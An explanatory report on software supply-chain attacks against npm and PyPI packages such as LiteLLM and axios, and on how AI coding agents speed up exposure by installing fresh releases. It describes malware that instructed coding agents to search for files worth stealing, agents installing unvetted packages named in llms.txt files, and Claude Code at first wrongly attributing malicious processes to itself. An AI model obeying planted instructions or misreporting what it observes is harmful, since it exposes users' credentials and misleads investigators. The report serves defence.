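# Fast-acting AI agents and short exposure windows: delaying, quarantining and staging software updates, and responding to incidents

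## How new software reaches an AI agent, and what the exposure window is

Programmers build most software from packages of code that other people wrote. They download these packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In a software supply-chain attack, someone puts malicious code into a package, and the registry distributes it to everyone who installs that package. Most malware on PyPI arrives as entirely new packages, many with names that resemble a popular one, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Malware is more dangerous when attackers add it to a new release of a package that thousands of projects already use, often after stealing a token that lets them publish.

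The exposure window starts when a malicious release is published and ends when nobody can install it any more. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* (2026) ends the window a little earlier, when security researchers reach a verdict on the package. That makes the window too short, because installations continue until the registry acts.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands, with little or no human approval of each step. It can therefore install a malicious package release before any person has looked at it. So can ordinary automation, such as continuous integration (CI) servers, which build and test software automatically and were fetching new packages unattended long before AI agents existed. Half of the organisations covered in Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) used at least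 one package within a day of its release. Finding an agent on a compromised machine therefore doesn't show that the agent caused the compromise.

### One installation, from request to running code

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for using language models from many providers. One version reached the laptop of an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch about six minutes after its upload. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the investigation.

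Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, installed LiteLLM without the engineer asking for it. Cursor was reconnecting to a tool server, a small program that gives an agent extra abilities through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It started the server with uvx, a command that downloads a Python program and everything it needs, then runs it immediately. The server required LiteLLM, but the server's developers had not specified a version, so uvx installed the newest one. It installed 77 packages in total.

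Developers often leave the version open on purpose, so that bug fixes arrive automatically. A malicious release numbered like a bug fix arrives the same way. In npm's notation, "^1.2.0" accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, "~1.21.0" accepts any from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.22.0, and a bare "7.5.4" accepts only that version. npm uses the "^" form by default when a developer adds a package (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025, *Pinning Is Futile*). FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that, of the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a requirement, 88% allowed the poisoned versions. Most of these set a minimum version and no maximum.

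A program's direct dependencies are the packages it names itself, and its transitive dependencies are the packages those need in turn. Projects on npm commonly have orders of magnitude more transitive dependencies than direct ones, and their developers don't choose the version ranges for the transitive ones. This limits how much developers can protect a project by pinning, which means naming one exact version for each direct dependency. A study by He and colleagues simulated how npm would have resolved real projects' dependencies over 12 months. For projects with 498 or more dependencies in total, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample, pinning the direct ones did not reduce exposure to malicious updates and could even increase it.

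A lockfile does better because it covers the whole dependency tree. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, it records each package's exact version, source and checksum, and flags any package that has an install script. A list of version numbers without checksums is weaker because the installer can't tell whether someone has swapped the file. On the FutureSearch laptop, the engineer's own project had an old, safe version of LiteLLM and capped the allowed range well below the malicious versions, but this didn't help because uvx ran the tool server outside the project. A package's developers also can't pass their lockfile on to the people who install it.

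Next the code has to run. On npm, the quickest route is an install script, which a package runs automatically while it is being installed. GitHub, which owns npm, explains that attackers favour these scripts because they would otherwise have to wait until somebody uses the package. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) describes version 12 of the npm command-line program, which GitHub released in July 2026 and which no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the user has approved them. How much this protects an agent depends on who approves the scripts. npm's manual lists a single command that approves every waiting script at once, and an agent with command-line access can run it as easily as a person can.

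The malicious code in LiteLLM ran without an npm-style install script. Version 1.82.8 contained a .pth file, which Python executes whenever it starts, so the payload ran as soon as any Python process started, including the installer's. In version 1.82.7, the payload ran only when a program loaded one particular module, so installing that version did no harm by itself.

The payload ran with the engineer's own permissions, so it could read everything the engineer could, including SSH keys (which open other servers), Google Cloud and Kubernetes credentials, shell history, and the .env files where developers keep passwords and API keys. Attackers can get more from servers. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware looked for a Kubernetes service token, and if it found one, it read every secret in the cluster and tried to plant a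 backdoor on each machine. CI servers also attract attackers because many hold tokens that can publish packages. The LiteLLM attack began with a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner.

FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* traces the compromise to an unpinned dependency and rules out prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads). No language model made a bad decision in this incident, and any editor that launched a helper program through uvx would have fetched the same file. AI contributed indirectly, because the helper existed to serve an agent and the editor started it without the user asking.

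### Publication and distribution as one act

Nobody at PyPI had to approve the malicious LiteLLM release before people could install it. A contributor to the Python developers' discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* noted that releases go live almost immediately and that there is no staging area. Datadog described npm similarly in April 2026, saying that publishing took seconds and made the new version immediately available worldwide.

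npm has since changed. In May 2026 it introduced an optional queue in which a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, described in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). In July it announced that it would scan every new release before anyone can install it. The scan typically takes about five minutes, and 15 or more at busy times, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). A release that passes still reaches the whole world in one step.

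PyPI now rejects new files for any release older than 14 days, which stops an attacker with a stolen token from adding a malicious file to a version that people have trusted for years. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) notes that a standard for staged previews is still to come.

### The channels by which agents take in code

Packages are the best-studied route into an agent's machine, but there are several others:

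- Packages that the agent adds to a project. A lockfile protects these, as long as the agent installs from it and doesn't regenerate it.
- One-off tool runners, such as uvx for Python and npx for JavaScript, which fetch a program and run it in a single step.
- Tool servers that an editor or agent starts through those same runners. With no fixed version, each start can become an update. FutureSearch has since moved its server to a remote machine, so its code no longer runs on users' laptops.
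- Editor extensions. The day before the LiteLLM attack, the same group hit extensions on Open VSX, a public registry for editor add-ons, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.
- Agent skills, folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The text alone can be enough, because an instruction to install a package leads back to the first channel.
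- Files inside a project. In an August 2026 attack on the JavaScript package keyv, The Hacker News reported, the project's repository also contained hooks for the coding agent Claude Code and the editor VS Code that could execute the payload.
- Reusable build steps on CI servers. Projects often refer to these by a movable tag, and in March 2026 attackers repointed the tags of two security scanners at malicious code.
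- The agent program itself. Cursor downloaded its own update on the morning of the LiteLLM attack and applied it a minute after the malware arrived.

### The phases of an attack

An attack on a package has six phases: publication, first installation, first detection, first report, quarantine (a registry's temporary block on a suspect release) or removal, and clean-up. Times are available for almost every phase of the LiteLLM case.

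| Phase | LiteLLM, March 24, 2026 (UTC) | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 10:39 and 10:52, one version each | Machines |
| First installation | 10:58 on the FutureSearch laptop, surely sooner elsewhere | Machines |
| First detection | 11:40 | An engineer with an AI agent |
| First report | 11:58 | A person |
| Quarantine | About 13:10 | People at PyPI |
| Clean-up | Open-ended | People, with software to help |

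Sources disagree about when this window closed. FutureSearch put the quarantine at 11:25, 46 minutes after the upload. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes. Counting from the upload at 10:39, that puts the first report at 11:58, the same minute the engineer emailed PyPI, according to the engineer's log. The engineer had just downloaded a copy from PyPI to check that it was still there, so 11:25 can't be right.

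Every step up to the theft is automated and fast. By 11:07, less than nine minutes after installation, the malware was already trying to install a permanent backdoor. The engineer detected it quickly partly by luck, because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes overloaded the laptop. Without that bug, the engineer might have noticed nothing. Claude Code helped with the search, though it first concluded that the strange processes were its own and the engineer had to press it. The search took 27 minutes from the first question to the discovery of the malicious file.

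How quickly PyPI quarantines a reported package has depended on a few people. According to Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, supported by volunteers and outside reporters. They handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours, which is fast for such a small team but slow compared with an infection that takes six minutes. Automating the last step doesn't necessarily help much. When the same campaign hit another package, telnyx, PyPI's software quarantined it automatically once trusted reporters had given the case enough weight, but that still took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report.

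On npm, the decision to block malware seems to be shifting from people to software. In April 2026 GitHub said that a person confirmed every malware detection before the registry acted, because with over 30,000 packages published a day, even a 1% rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of honest publishers. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* argues that a person can't review detections within a five-minute scan, so software must now be deciding what to block. That is probably right for the clear cases, but GitHub says it holds some releases for manual review.

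Clean-up has no fixed end, because stolen credentials keep working until someone replaces them. Automation can also undo the clean-up. After the FutureSearch engineer deleted the malware and reopened Cursor, the editor triggered the malicious package again.

### The exposure relation

A simple product gives the size of the damage to a first approximation:

exposed installations = installations per minute × share that takes the newest version × minutes in the window

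PyPI provides all the numbers for LiteLLM. People and machines installed the package about 1,700 times a minute, some 40 to 50% of installations took the latest version, and the exposure window lasted 152 minutes. Multiplying these, with a share of 46%, gives about 119,000 downloads, which matches PyPI's count. The match doesn't test the formula, because PyPI calculated the share from the download count, but it does show that each extra minute added nearly 800 downloads. At a steady rate, about 62,000 downloads came before anyone reported the malware and another 56,000 came before anyone acted on the report.

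Downloads can outnumber compromised machines, because one CI server may fetch the same file dozens of times, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on many of the computers that received it. The product also covers only one package. If the malware steals publishing tokens and uses them to poison other packages, each of those has its own exposure window.

A computer that fetches the newest LiteLLM once a week, at a random moment, has a 1.5% chance of doing so during a 152-minute exposure window. The chance rises to about 11% if it fetches once a day and 100% if it fetches once an hour. Fetching more often than that adds downloads but no more victims. Agents therefore increase the risk most where they turn weekly fetches into hourly ones. A CI server that rebuilds everything from scratch each hour was already certain to be exposed.

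Agents can raise the first factor, the number of installations, by working in many sessions at once, setting up a fresh environment for each task or restarting their tool servers. They can raise the second, the share of installations that take the newest version, by adding packages without naming a version or by installing through a one-off runner that doesn't read the project's lockfile. They can directly affect the third, the length of the window, only by shortening it, as Claude Code probably did here by helping to find the malware.

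Registries and researchers can shorten the window for everyone by detecting, reporting and blocking malicious releases sooner. A company that only installs packages has little influence over that, but it has a lot over its own share. It can lower that share with lockfiles, a cooldown (a rule on the installing side that refuses any release younger than a chosen age) and a filter between the company and the registry. GitHub now offers a filter that can block downloads for reasons such as package age or install scripts, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026). A one-day cooldown on every way a company's machines install Python packages would have reduced its share for the malicious LiteLLM to zero, however many agents it ran.

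## How long malicious releases stayed up in real attacks

The start of an exposure window is easy to date because registries record the time of every upload to the second. Datadog's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) notes that npm keeps this timestamp even after it deletes the release. The end is harder to date because registries often give only a rough removal time, so investigators have to place it between the last documented download and the first failed attempt. Timelines can also be misread because one company's log is in US Eastern time and another's in Pacific time, or because attackers published two malicious versions, each with its own start time.

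None of the malicious releases below infected further packages by itself. Package worms do that, and they need a different calculation.

### axios, minute by minute

JavaScript programs use the package axios to make web requests. It has over 100 million downloads a week, according to Huntress, a company that monitors other businesses' computers for attacks. In March 2026 attackers got into the lead maintainer's PC by tricking the maintainer with a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, according to the maintainer's post-mortem, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026). They put their malware in a separate package, plain-crypto-js, and made axios depend on it, without changing axios's own code. They had published a harmless version of plain-crypto-js about 18 hours before the malicious one so that the package would have some history.

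The times below come from Huntress, Datadog and Sophos (2026), another security company.

| Time (UTC), March 30–31, 2026 | Relative to the axios release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:59:12 | 23 min before | Attackers publish the malicious plain-crypto-js |
| 00:05:41 | 16 min before | A scanner run by the security company Socket flags it |
| 00:21:58 | 0 | Attackers publish axios 1.14.1, which depends on it |
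| 00:23:27 | 89 s after | First infection that Huntress observed, on a Mac |
| About 00:45 | 23 min | First activity on Sophos customers' machines |
| 01:00:57 | 39 min | Attackers publish a second poisoned version, 0.30.4 |
| 01:38 | 1 h 16 min | Another axios maintainer proposes a fix on GitHub that would mark the versions as bad |
| 01:49 | 1 h 27 min | A Huntress analyst notices the same odd program at several customers |
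| 02:19 | 1 h 57 min | The security company StepSecurity posts a warning on GitHub, which the attackers delete |
| 02:56 | 2 h 34 min | Huntress staff see Socket's public alarm |
| 03:25 to 03:29 | 3 h 3 min to 3 h 7 min | npm removes plain-crypto-js |
| 03:30 to 03:40 | 3 h 8 min to 3 h 18 min | npm removes the poisoned axios versions |

Huntress calls Socket's post the first public alarm. The maintainer's proposal at 01:38 and StepSecurity's warning at 02:19 were also public, but hardly anyone would have seen them. For a company installing axios, the removal of plain-crypto-js matters more than the removal of axios itself, because after that, new installations of the poisoned axios could no longer fetch the malware. Measured to that point, the window was a little over three hours.

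Huntress found 135 computers among its customers that had contacted the attackers' server. The total, including computers outside its customer base, was probably much higher. At 100 million downloads a week, axios averages about 1.8 million in three hours. The share of these downloads that were the newest version is unknown, and lockfiles may have kept it small, but even 1% would be 18,000 downloads.

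AI agents account for some of the infections. During the investigation, a Huntress analyst wrote that infections were "coming from multiple sources and not just OpenClaw", an AI agent that people run on their own computers. This suggests that investigators had suspected OpenClaw early on. Another source was a development tool for WordPress. Huntress doesn't break down the 135 computers by cause. It says the 89-second infection is consistent with ordinary build servers and developers' machines that accept any new 1.x version and have no lockfile.

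### Why a flag after six minutes stopped nothing

Socket's scanner flagged plain-crypto-js six and a half minutes after its upload and 16 minutes before axios depended on it. The scanner was fast enough, but npm did not remove the package when it was flagged. If it had, the attackers would have had to start again.

At 00:05 plain-crypto-js was a new package that nobody used, so npm's staff, who still had to confirm every detection by hand, had no obvious reason to prioritize a warning about it. The warning became urgent at 00:21, but somebody then had to connect the package with axios.

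Socket also cannot remove packages from npm. When a scanning company flags a release, only customers whose installers check its verdicts are protected, and everyone else can keep downloading it. The same thing had happened with LiteLLM a week earlier. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the company's tools blocked the malicious versions within seconds, but they stayed on PyPI for at least two hours. An automated analysis by the Open Source Security Foundation also identified version 1.82.8 as malicious. The finding is timestamped 11:15 UTC, 23 minutes after the upload and 43 minutes before anyone reported the package to PyPI. But OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, did not import the finding until two days later, according to its entry *MAL-2026-2144* (2026).

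People then add their own delays, often for good reasons. StepSecurity's software rejected axios 1.14.1 as soon as it appeared. *Behind the Scenes* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the staff then checked the code by hand and searched social media and competitors' blogs in case someone had already reported it or knew something they didn't. A false alarm about such a popular package would have done serious harm, so I don't think the caution was excessive. After the company posted warnings, the attackers, who also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account, deleted them about 20 times.

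It therefore makes sense to measure both the time to the first private verdict that a release is malicious and the time to the first report that reaches someone who can remove it. For axios, these were well over an hour apart. npm now scans releases before anyone can install them, which could close that gap if its scanner catches what Socket's did.

### LiteLLM: 119,000 downloads or 47,000

PyPI reported 119,000 malicious downloads of LiteLLM in 152 minutes, or 783 a minute, compared with the normal 1,700 installations a minute. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the estimate that about 46% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version.

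The count and the window are fairly solid, but the share of installations that took the newest version also depends on the normal installation rate, which is less certain. PyPI derives its 1,700 a minute from a range of 15 to 20 million installations a week, and the two ends of that range give shares of 53% and 39%. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports roughly 3 million LiteLLM downloads a day, which gives 38%. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports 3.4 million a day, which gives 33%. The share was therefore roughly a third to a half. The attack also fell on a Tuesday, when build servers are probably busier than average, which would lower the share further.

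Many accounts give much smaller figures of 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. Both come from FutureSearch, which searched PyPI's public download logs only up to 11:25, when it mistakenly thought the quarantine began. The 46,996 is best read as a count for the first 46 minutes of a window more than three times as long.

On that reading, FutureSearch's count averages 1,022 downloads a minute, while the remaining 72,000 or so downloads, spread over 106 minutes, average only about 680 a minute. Either demand fell during the attack or PyPI and FutureSearch filtered the logs differently. If demand fell, about 69,000 downloads came before the first report, rather than the 62,000 expected at a steady rate.

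PyPI's figure for how long the packages were live deserves the most weight, because PyPI imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) understates the window at about 40 minutes, and Corgea (2026), a security company, still gave "roughly forty minutes" in August. Snyk overstates it at three hours, with the quarantine at about 13:38.

A mistake of this kind can leave a compromised machine undiscovered. LiteLLM's page includes scripts that search a company's build logs for the bad versions, by default from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC. According to PyPI's figures, the quarantine came at about 13:11, 27 minutes after the search window ends. At the later, slower rate, about 18,000 downloads happened in those 27 minutes. A company that corrected the date in the script but not the hours would have missed any of its builds that made those downloads. According to the same page, people should consider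 themselves at risk until 16:00, so that is a safer end time for the search.

By 11:25, FutureSearch's logs had recorded 14,532 downloads of version 1.82.7, which was the newest for only 13 minutes, and 32,464 of version 1.82.8, which ran its payload whenever Python started. If few people downloaded 1.82.7 after 1.82.8 appeared, about 104,000 of the 119,000 downloads were of 1.82.8, the more dangerous version.

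### The second attack on LiteLLM

Attackers poisoned LiteLLM again on October 21, 2026, uploading version 1.107.0 to PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's staff noticed shortly before 13:00, and the release was frozen by 13:23, about 1 hour 43 minutes after the upload. The same malware had also gone out in Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to them. One attack can have several exposure windows, and a company that checked only its Python installations would have missed the longer one here.

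*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is about 480 a minute, well below March's 783. The drop is weak evidence at best that the lockfiles and cooldowns companies may have adopted in between reduced downloads. A sound comparison would require LiteLLM's normal download rate in October and the same method of counting in both months.

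Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. A company that heard about the attack the moment PyPI froze the release had less than three hours to replace its credentials.

AI agents played a part in this attack because of the access they had, not because they installed updates quickly. LiteLLM ran an experimental platform whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. In May someone accidentally published the platform's master key. The company removed the file but never revoked the key. The agents used a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the whole organisation, and on October 10 the attackers used the key to steal it. They later collected tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM normally required approval for releases from a special account tied to a physical device in its office.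 That week it had relaxed the rule so that it could publish more often, and any two engineers could release a version. The attackers used one token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let them switch off the rule anyway.

### telnyx, chalk and debug, and Nx

Three days after the March attack on LiteLLM, the same group poisoned telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantined the package after 3 hours 42 minutes. This was 70 minutes longer than it took to quarantine LiteLLM, even though people were already on alert and software made the final decision. The most likely reason is that fewer people use telnyx, so fewer could have noticed the attack. The malware was also harder to spot because it ran only when a program loaded telnyx, and it downloaded its second part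 hidden in a sound file, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

The attack on chalk and debug on September 8, 2025, shows that download counts can be a poor measure of harm. The attackers used a phishing email that imitated npm's support staff to get a maintainer's login, then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The security company Aikido got its first alerts at 13:16 UTC. About two hours later, the maintainer confirmed the takeover and removal of the malicious versions began. Packages with two billion weekly downloads average about 24 million downloads in two hours, counting all versions. But the malware worked only in web browsers, where it redirected cryptocurrency payments. Downloading it to a build server did no harm unless the server then built a website that included the malicious code,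 and the attackers earned very little.

The attack on Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, had a worse outcome even though Nx had fewer users. According to Nx's timeline, attackers published the first malicious version at 22:32 UTC on August 26, 2025, and a user reported it on GitHub at 00:30 the next day. npm removed the malicious versions at 02:44, 4 hours 12 minutes after the first was published. An install script stole credentials and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

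Once installed, the Nx malware also looked for AI coding agents on the victim's machine, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini tool, and instructed them to search for files worth stealing. The installations had causes that predate AI agents. For example, an editor extension for Nx fetched the latest version whenever it started, so opening the editor could be enough to install the malware. Seven months later, Cursor and uvx fetched a malicious version of LiteLLM in much the same way.

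### XZ Utils, the slow case

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in almost every Linux system. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a maintainer, and on February 24, 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed it on March 29 after looking into why remote logins were taking half a second too long. The exposure window lasted 34 days, more than 300 times as long as LiteLLM's.

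The XZ Utils backdoor did very little damage, even though its 34-day window was long enough to catch every machine that updates once a week, because Linux distributions don't pass new releases straight to most of their users. The backdoored versions had reached test editions and a few that update continuously, but not the main stable editions that most servers run. In the exposure relation, the number of minutes was very large and the share that took the newest version was close to zero. For npm and PyPI packages, the window is usually short and the share is high. A one-week cooldown would not have helped against XZ Utils, because the release would still have looked clean when the week ended.

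### The windows side by side

All times in this table run from the first malicious release of the package itself. A dash means that no reliable time is available.

| Attack | First known installation | First automated flag | First report or public confirmation | Removal or quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| axios, March 2026 | 89 s | 16 min before release | 1 h 16 min on GitHub; widely visible by 2 h 34 min | 3 h 3 min to 3 h 18 min |
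| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 19 min | Seconds | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | – | – | Under 1 h 20 min, by LiteLLM's own staff | 1 h 43 min; Docker images 2 h 40 min |
| telnyx, March 2026 | – | – | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
| chalk/debug, September 2025 | – | Minutes | About 2 h | From about 2 h |
| Nx, August 2025 | – | – | 1 h 58 min | 4 h 12 min |
| XZ Utils, February 2024 | – | None | 34 days | 34 days |

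In the March attack on LiteLLM and the attacks on telnyx and Nx, where the times are clearest, the malicious releases had been up for about half of their total time online before anyone reported them. If registries had removed each package as soon as it was reported, they would have roughly halved the exposure. Shortening the remaining time depends on how soon someone notices a malicious release and reports it.

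Only two attacks in the table have a usable time for the first installation, and each time depends on who was monitoring. Sophos first saw axios activity about 20 minutes after Huntress did, because it has different customers. The first installation of axios may have come well before the 89-second mark.

### What these attacks leave out

The table includes only attacks that somebody caught, so the sample leans towards malware that is easy to catch. The March malware in LiteLLM overloaded a laptop because of a programming mistake, and the XZ backdoor slowed down logins. Quieter malware could last longer.

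I don't think luck explains all the short windows, though. The October version of the LiteLLM malware left a marker file after its first run, presumably to avoid starting repeatedly as its predecessor had, yet it was still removed faster than the March version. Scanners had also flagged the March version independently of the overloaded laptop, so somebody would probably have reported it soon anyway.

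A larger bias is that these packages are popular, with so many users that somebody was bound to look at them soon. Little-used packages can go unnoticed for months. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate, Sykosch and colleagues, 2020) studied 174 malicious packages from several registries and found that they had been available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported them. The figure is old, and registries act faster now. PyPI's record of closing most reports within four hours isn't comparable with the 209 days, because it is measured from when a report arrives.

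An average over packages describes how long a typical piece of malware stays up, but for someone who installs software, it matters more how many people each one reaches. A malicious package with ten downloads a day would collect 2,090 downloads in 209 days, and LiteLLM's malware passed that number in under three minutes. Someone who mostly installs popular packages faces exposure windows of hours, but can't rely on windows that short if their agent picks up obscure packages.

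Download counts can also overstate or understate the number of infections. FutureSearch treats the 23,142 downloads of LiteLLM 1.82.8 through pip, Python's standard installer, as 23,142 infected environments. But repeat downloads by build servers and downloads by researchers studying the malware inflate that number. One of PyPI's 119,000 downloads was the FutureSearch engineer's own test. However, a company with a local cache may download a package once and install it on hundreds of machines. The registry doesn't log those later installations, which can continue after it has stopped serving the release.

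Even on an infected machine, the malware may not work properly. Datadog found that on typical build servers, the Linux version of the axios malware sent the attackers a list of files and then crashed. It also found that the Windows version set itself to run at every login, but another bug kept it from starting its main program. Huntress, however, describes the Windows version as fully functional.

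*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the March attack may also have exposed hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. According to Corgea, researchers reconstructed the underlying estimate of 434,000 from data about a wider campaign, which began with the security scanner Trivy five days before LiteLLM. The estimate counts pipelines whose secrets may have leaked, whether or not anyone used those secrets. It is more than three times the number of malicious LiteLLM downloads that PyPI recorded. Unless caches multiplied those downloads several times over, most of the pipelines must have leaked their secrets through something other than LiteLLM.

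## Measuring how fast, and how carelessly, AI agents install packages

A registry's download log also doesn't show whether a person, a CI server or an AI agent started an installation. We can better judge how much agents add to the risk if we know how many packages they install, how new those releases are, and whether anyone or anything checks them first. Researchers have some figures on the number of packages and on the checking, but very little on the age of the releases, which matters most when an exposure window lasts only hours.

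### How many packages agents install

The company Bloom Security measured millions of agents in dozens of organisations. Each agent installed between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). The average computer ran three agents, which together installed about 70 packages a month. Developers' machines ran five or more agents, which together installed up to about 350 packages a month.

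The figure for the average computer is consistent with the other figures, since three agents each installing 0.8 packages a day would install 72 a month. The figure for developers' machines is harder to reconcile. Adebayo also reports two to three direct installations a day on these machines, which is only 60 to 90 a month. Five agents each installing two to three packages a day would reach 350 a month, but that rate is well above the stated range of 0.3 to 1.2 per agent.

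These counts leave out transitive dependencies, which can add dozens of packages to a single installation. Bloom's figures also include no comparison with people or CI servers, so they can't show whether agents install more packages than companies' existing automation.

### Old versions in one file, the newest in another

Pull requests, which are code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, show what agents choose in real projects. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) analysed 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. Agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests and people wrote 6,618. Version updates made up 25.5% of the agents' dependency changes and 15.8% of the people's.

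Agents made fewer version updates per pull request than people did, although updates were a larger share of agents' dependency changes. People changed about 9.6 dependencies per pull request and agents about 1.6, which works out to about 1.5 version updates for people and about 0.4 for agents.

The researchers checked whether each package version that was added or updated to had a security flaw that was already public at the time. Agents chose such a version 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched release already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. These choices were also harder to repair than people's, because 37% required moving to a new major version, which can break a program, compared with 13% for people. Overall, agents fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while people fixed 1,975 and introduced 659.

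With nearly 40,000 choices on each side, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it might reflect different kinds of work. Singla and colleagues warn that they don't know whether the agents and the people had similar tasks. For example, someone working through a list of security warnings will fix many flaws in a single pull request. The ranking also depends on the denominator. Per 100 pull requests, agents introduced about 3 vulnerable versions and people about 10.

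The study provides little evidence about newly uploaded malware. Flaws usually become public some time after a release, so a version with a known flaw tends to be old, and an agent that picks an old version avoids malware that an attacker has just uploaded.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, measured how old the library versions that language models choose can be. They built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, and asked ten models to answer them in Python. In one test, the models had to note each library's version in a code comment. In the other, they wrote a requirements file, the list of packages that Python's installer reads.

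In the comments, the models' median choice was a release from 9 to 31 months before their training data ended. The models also tended to give the same versions. For requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75% of the versions given were the same release. Wang and colleagues think this is because older releases appear more often in the training data.

In the requirements files, most models usually left the version out. The table gives the results for the three commercial models.

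| Model | Libraries with a version, in comments | Libraries with a version, in requirements files | Tasks with a known flaw, comments | Tasks with a known flaw, requirements files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 6% | 46% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 15% | 51% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 51% | 31% |

If a requirements file names no version, the installer normally takes the newest. The same model can therefore give a project a two-year-old release or one published minutes ago, depending on the format the user requested. Older versions happen to protect against new malware, but they have more known flaws, and the protection covers only direct dependencies.

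About 11% of the versions in the comments didn't exist or belonged to a package name that wasn't on PyPI. Depending on the model, between 124 and 472 of the 1,000 tasks failed because the packages wouldn't install. An agent that hit this error might well retry without specifying a version and get the newest release. PinTrace can't show how often that happens, because it tested models that wrote an answer once, not agents that run commands and react to errors. All ten models came out before April 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

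Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws made almost no difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with the warning than without it. Giving them a list of safer versions cut the share of tasks with a known flaw from 37–56% to 11–28%.

### Installing a package because a document names it

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which guides language models through the site's documentation. Researchers at an Israeli start-up searched these files for packages and web addresses that nobody had registered. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that they found 8,265 files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. Of these files, 120 pointed to at least one unregistered package or address. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex,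 and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons for this, including renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and documentation that a model had made up.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. A Fortune 500 company's network made contact within an hour. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the experiment, reports that the first contact came within four minutes and one from a second Fortune 500 company came within the hour. A few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded the chain of programs that had started each installation, and some chains included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

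This is good evidence that agents on company networks install packages that nobody there has vetted, and some of these packages were probably very new. It's much weaker evidence of how often they do so. The time to the first contact depends on how many machines were following those instructions, and nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. Most llms.txt files seem to go unread. Common Crawl, which archives the web, cites a study of 137,210 domains by the company Ahrefs, in which 97% of the llms.txt files received no requests.

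三村 reports that in the start-up's laboratory tests, agents given only a vendor's name sometimes found the instructions in its official documentation and installed the unregistered package. The researchers also found that someone had already used the trick. The documentation of Clerk, a login service, contained a command whose name a stranger had registered on npm for a package that sent information about the installing machine to an outside server. Clerk has since corrected the documentation.

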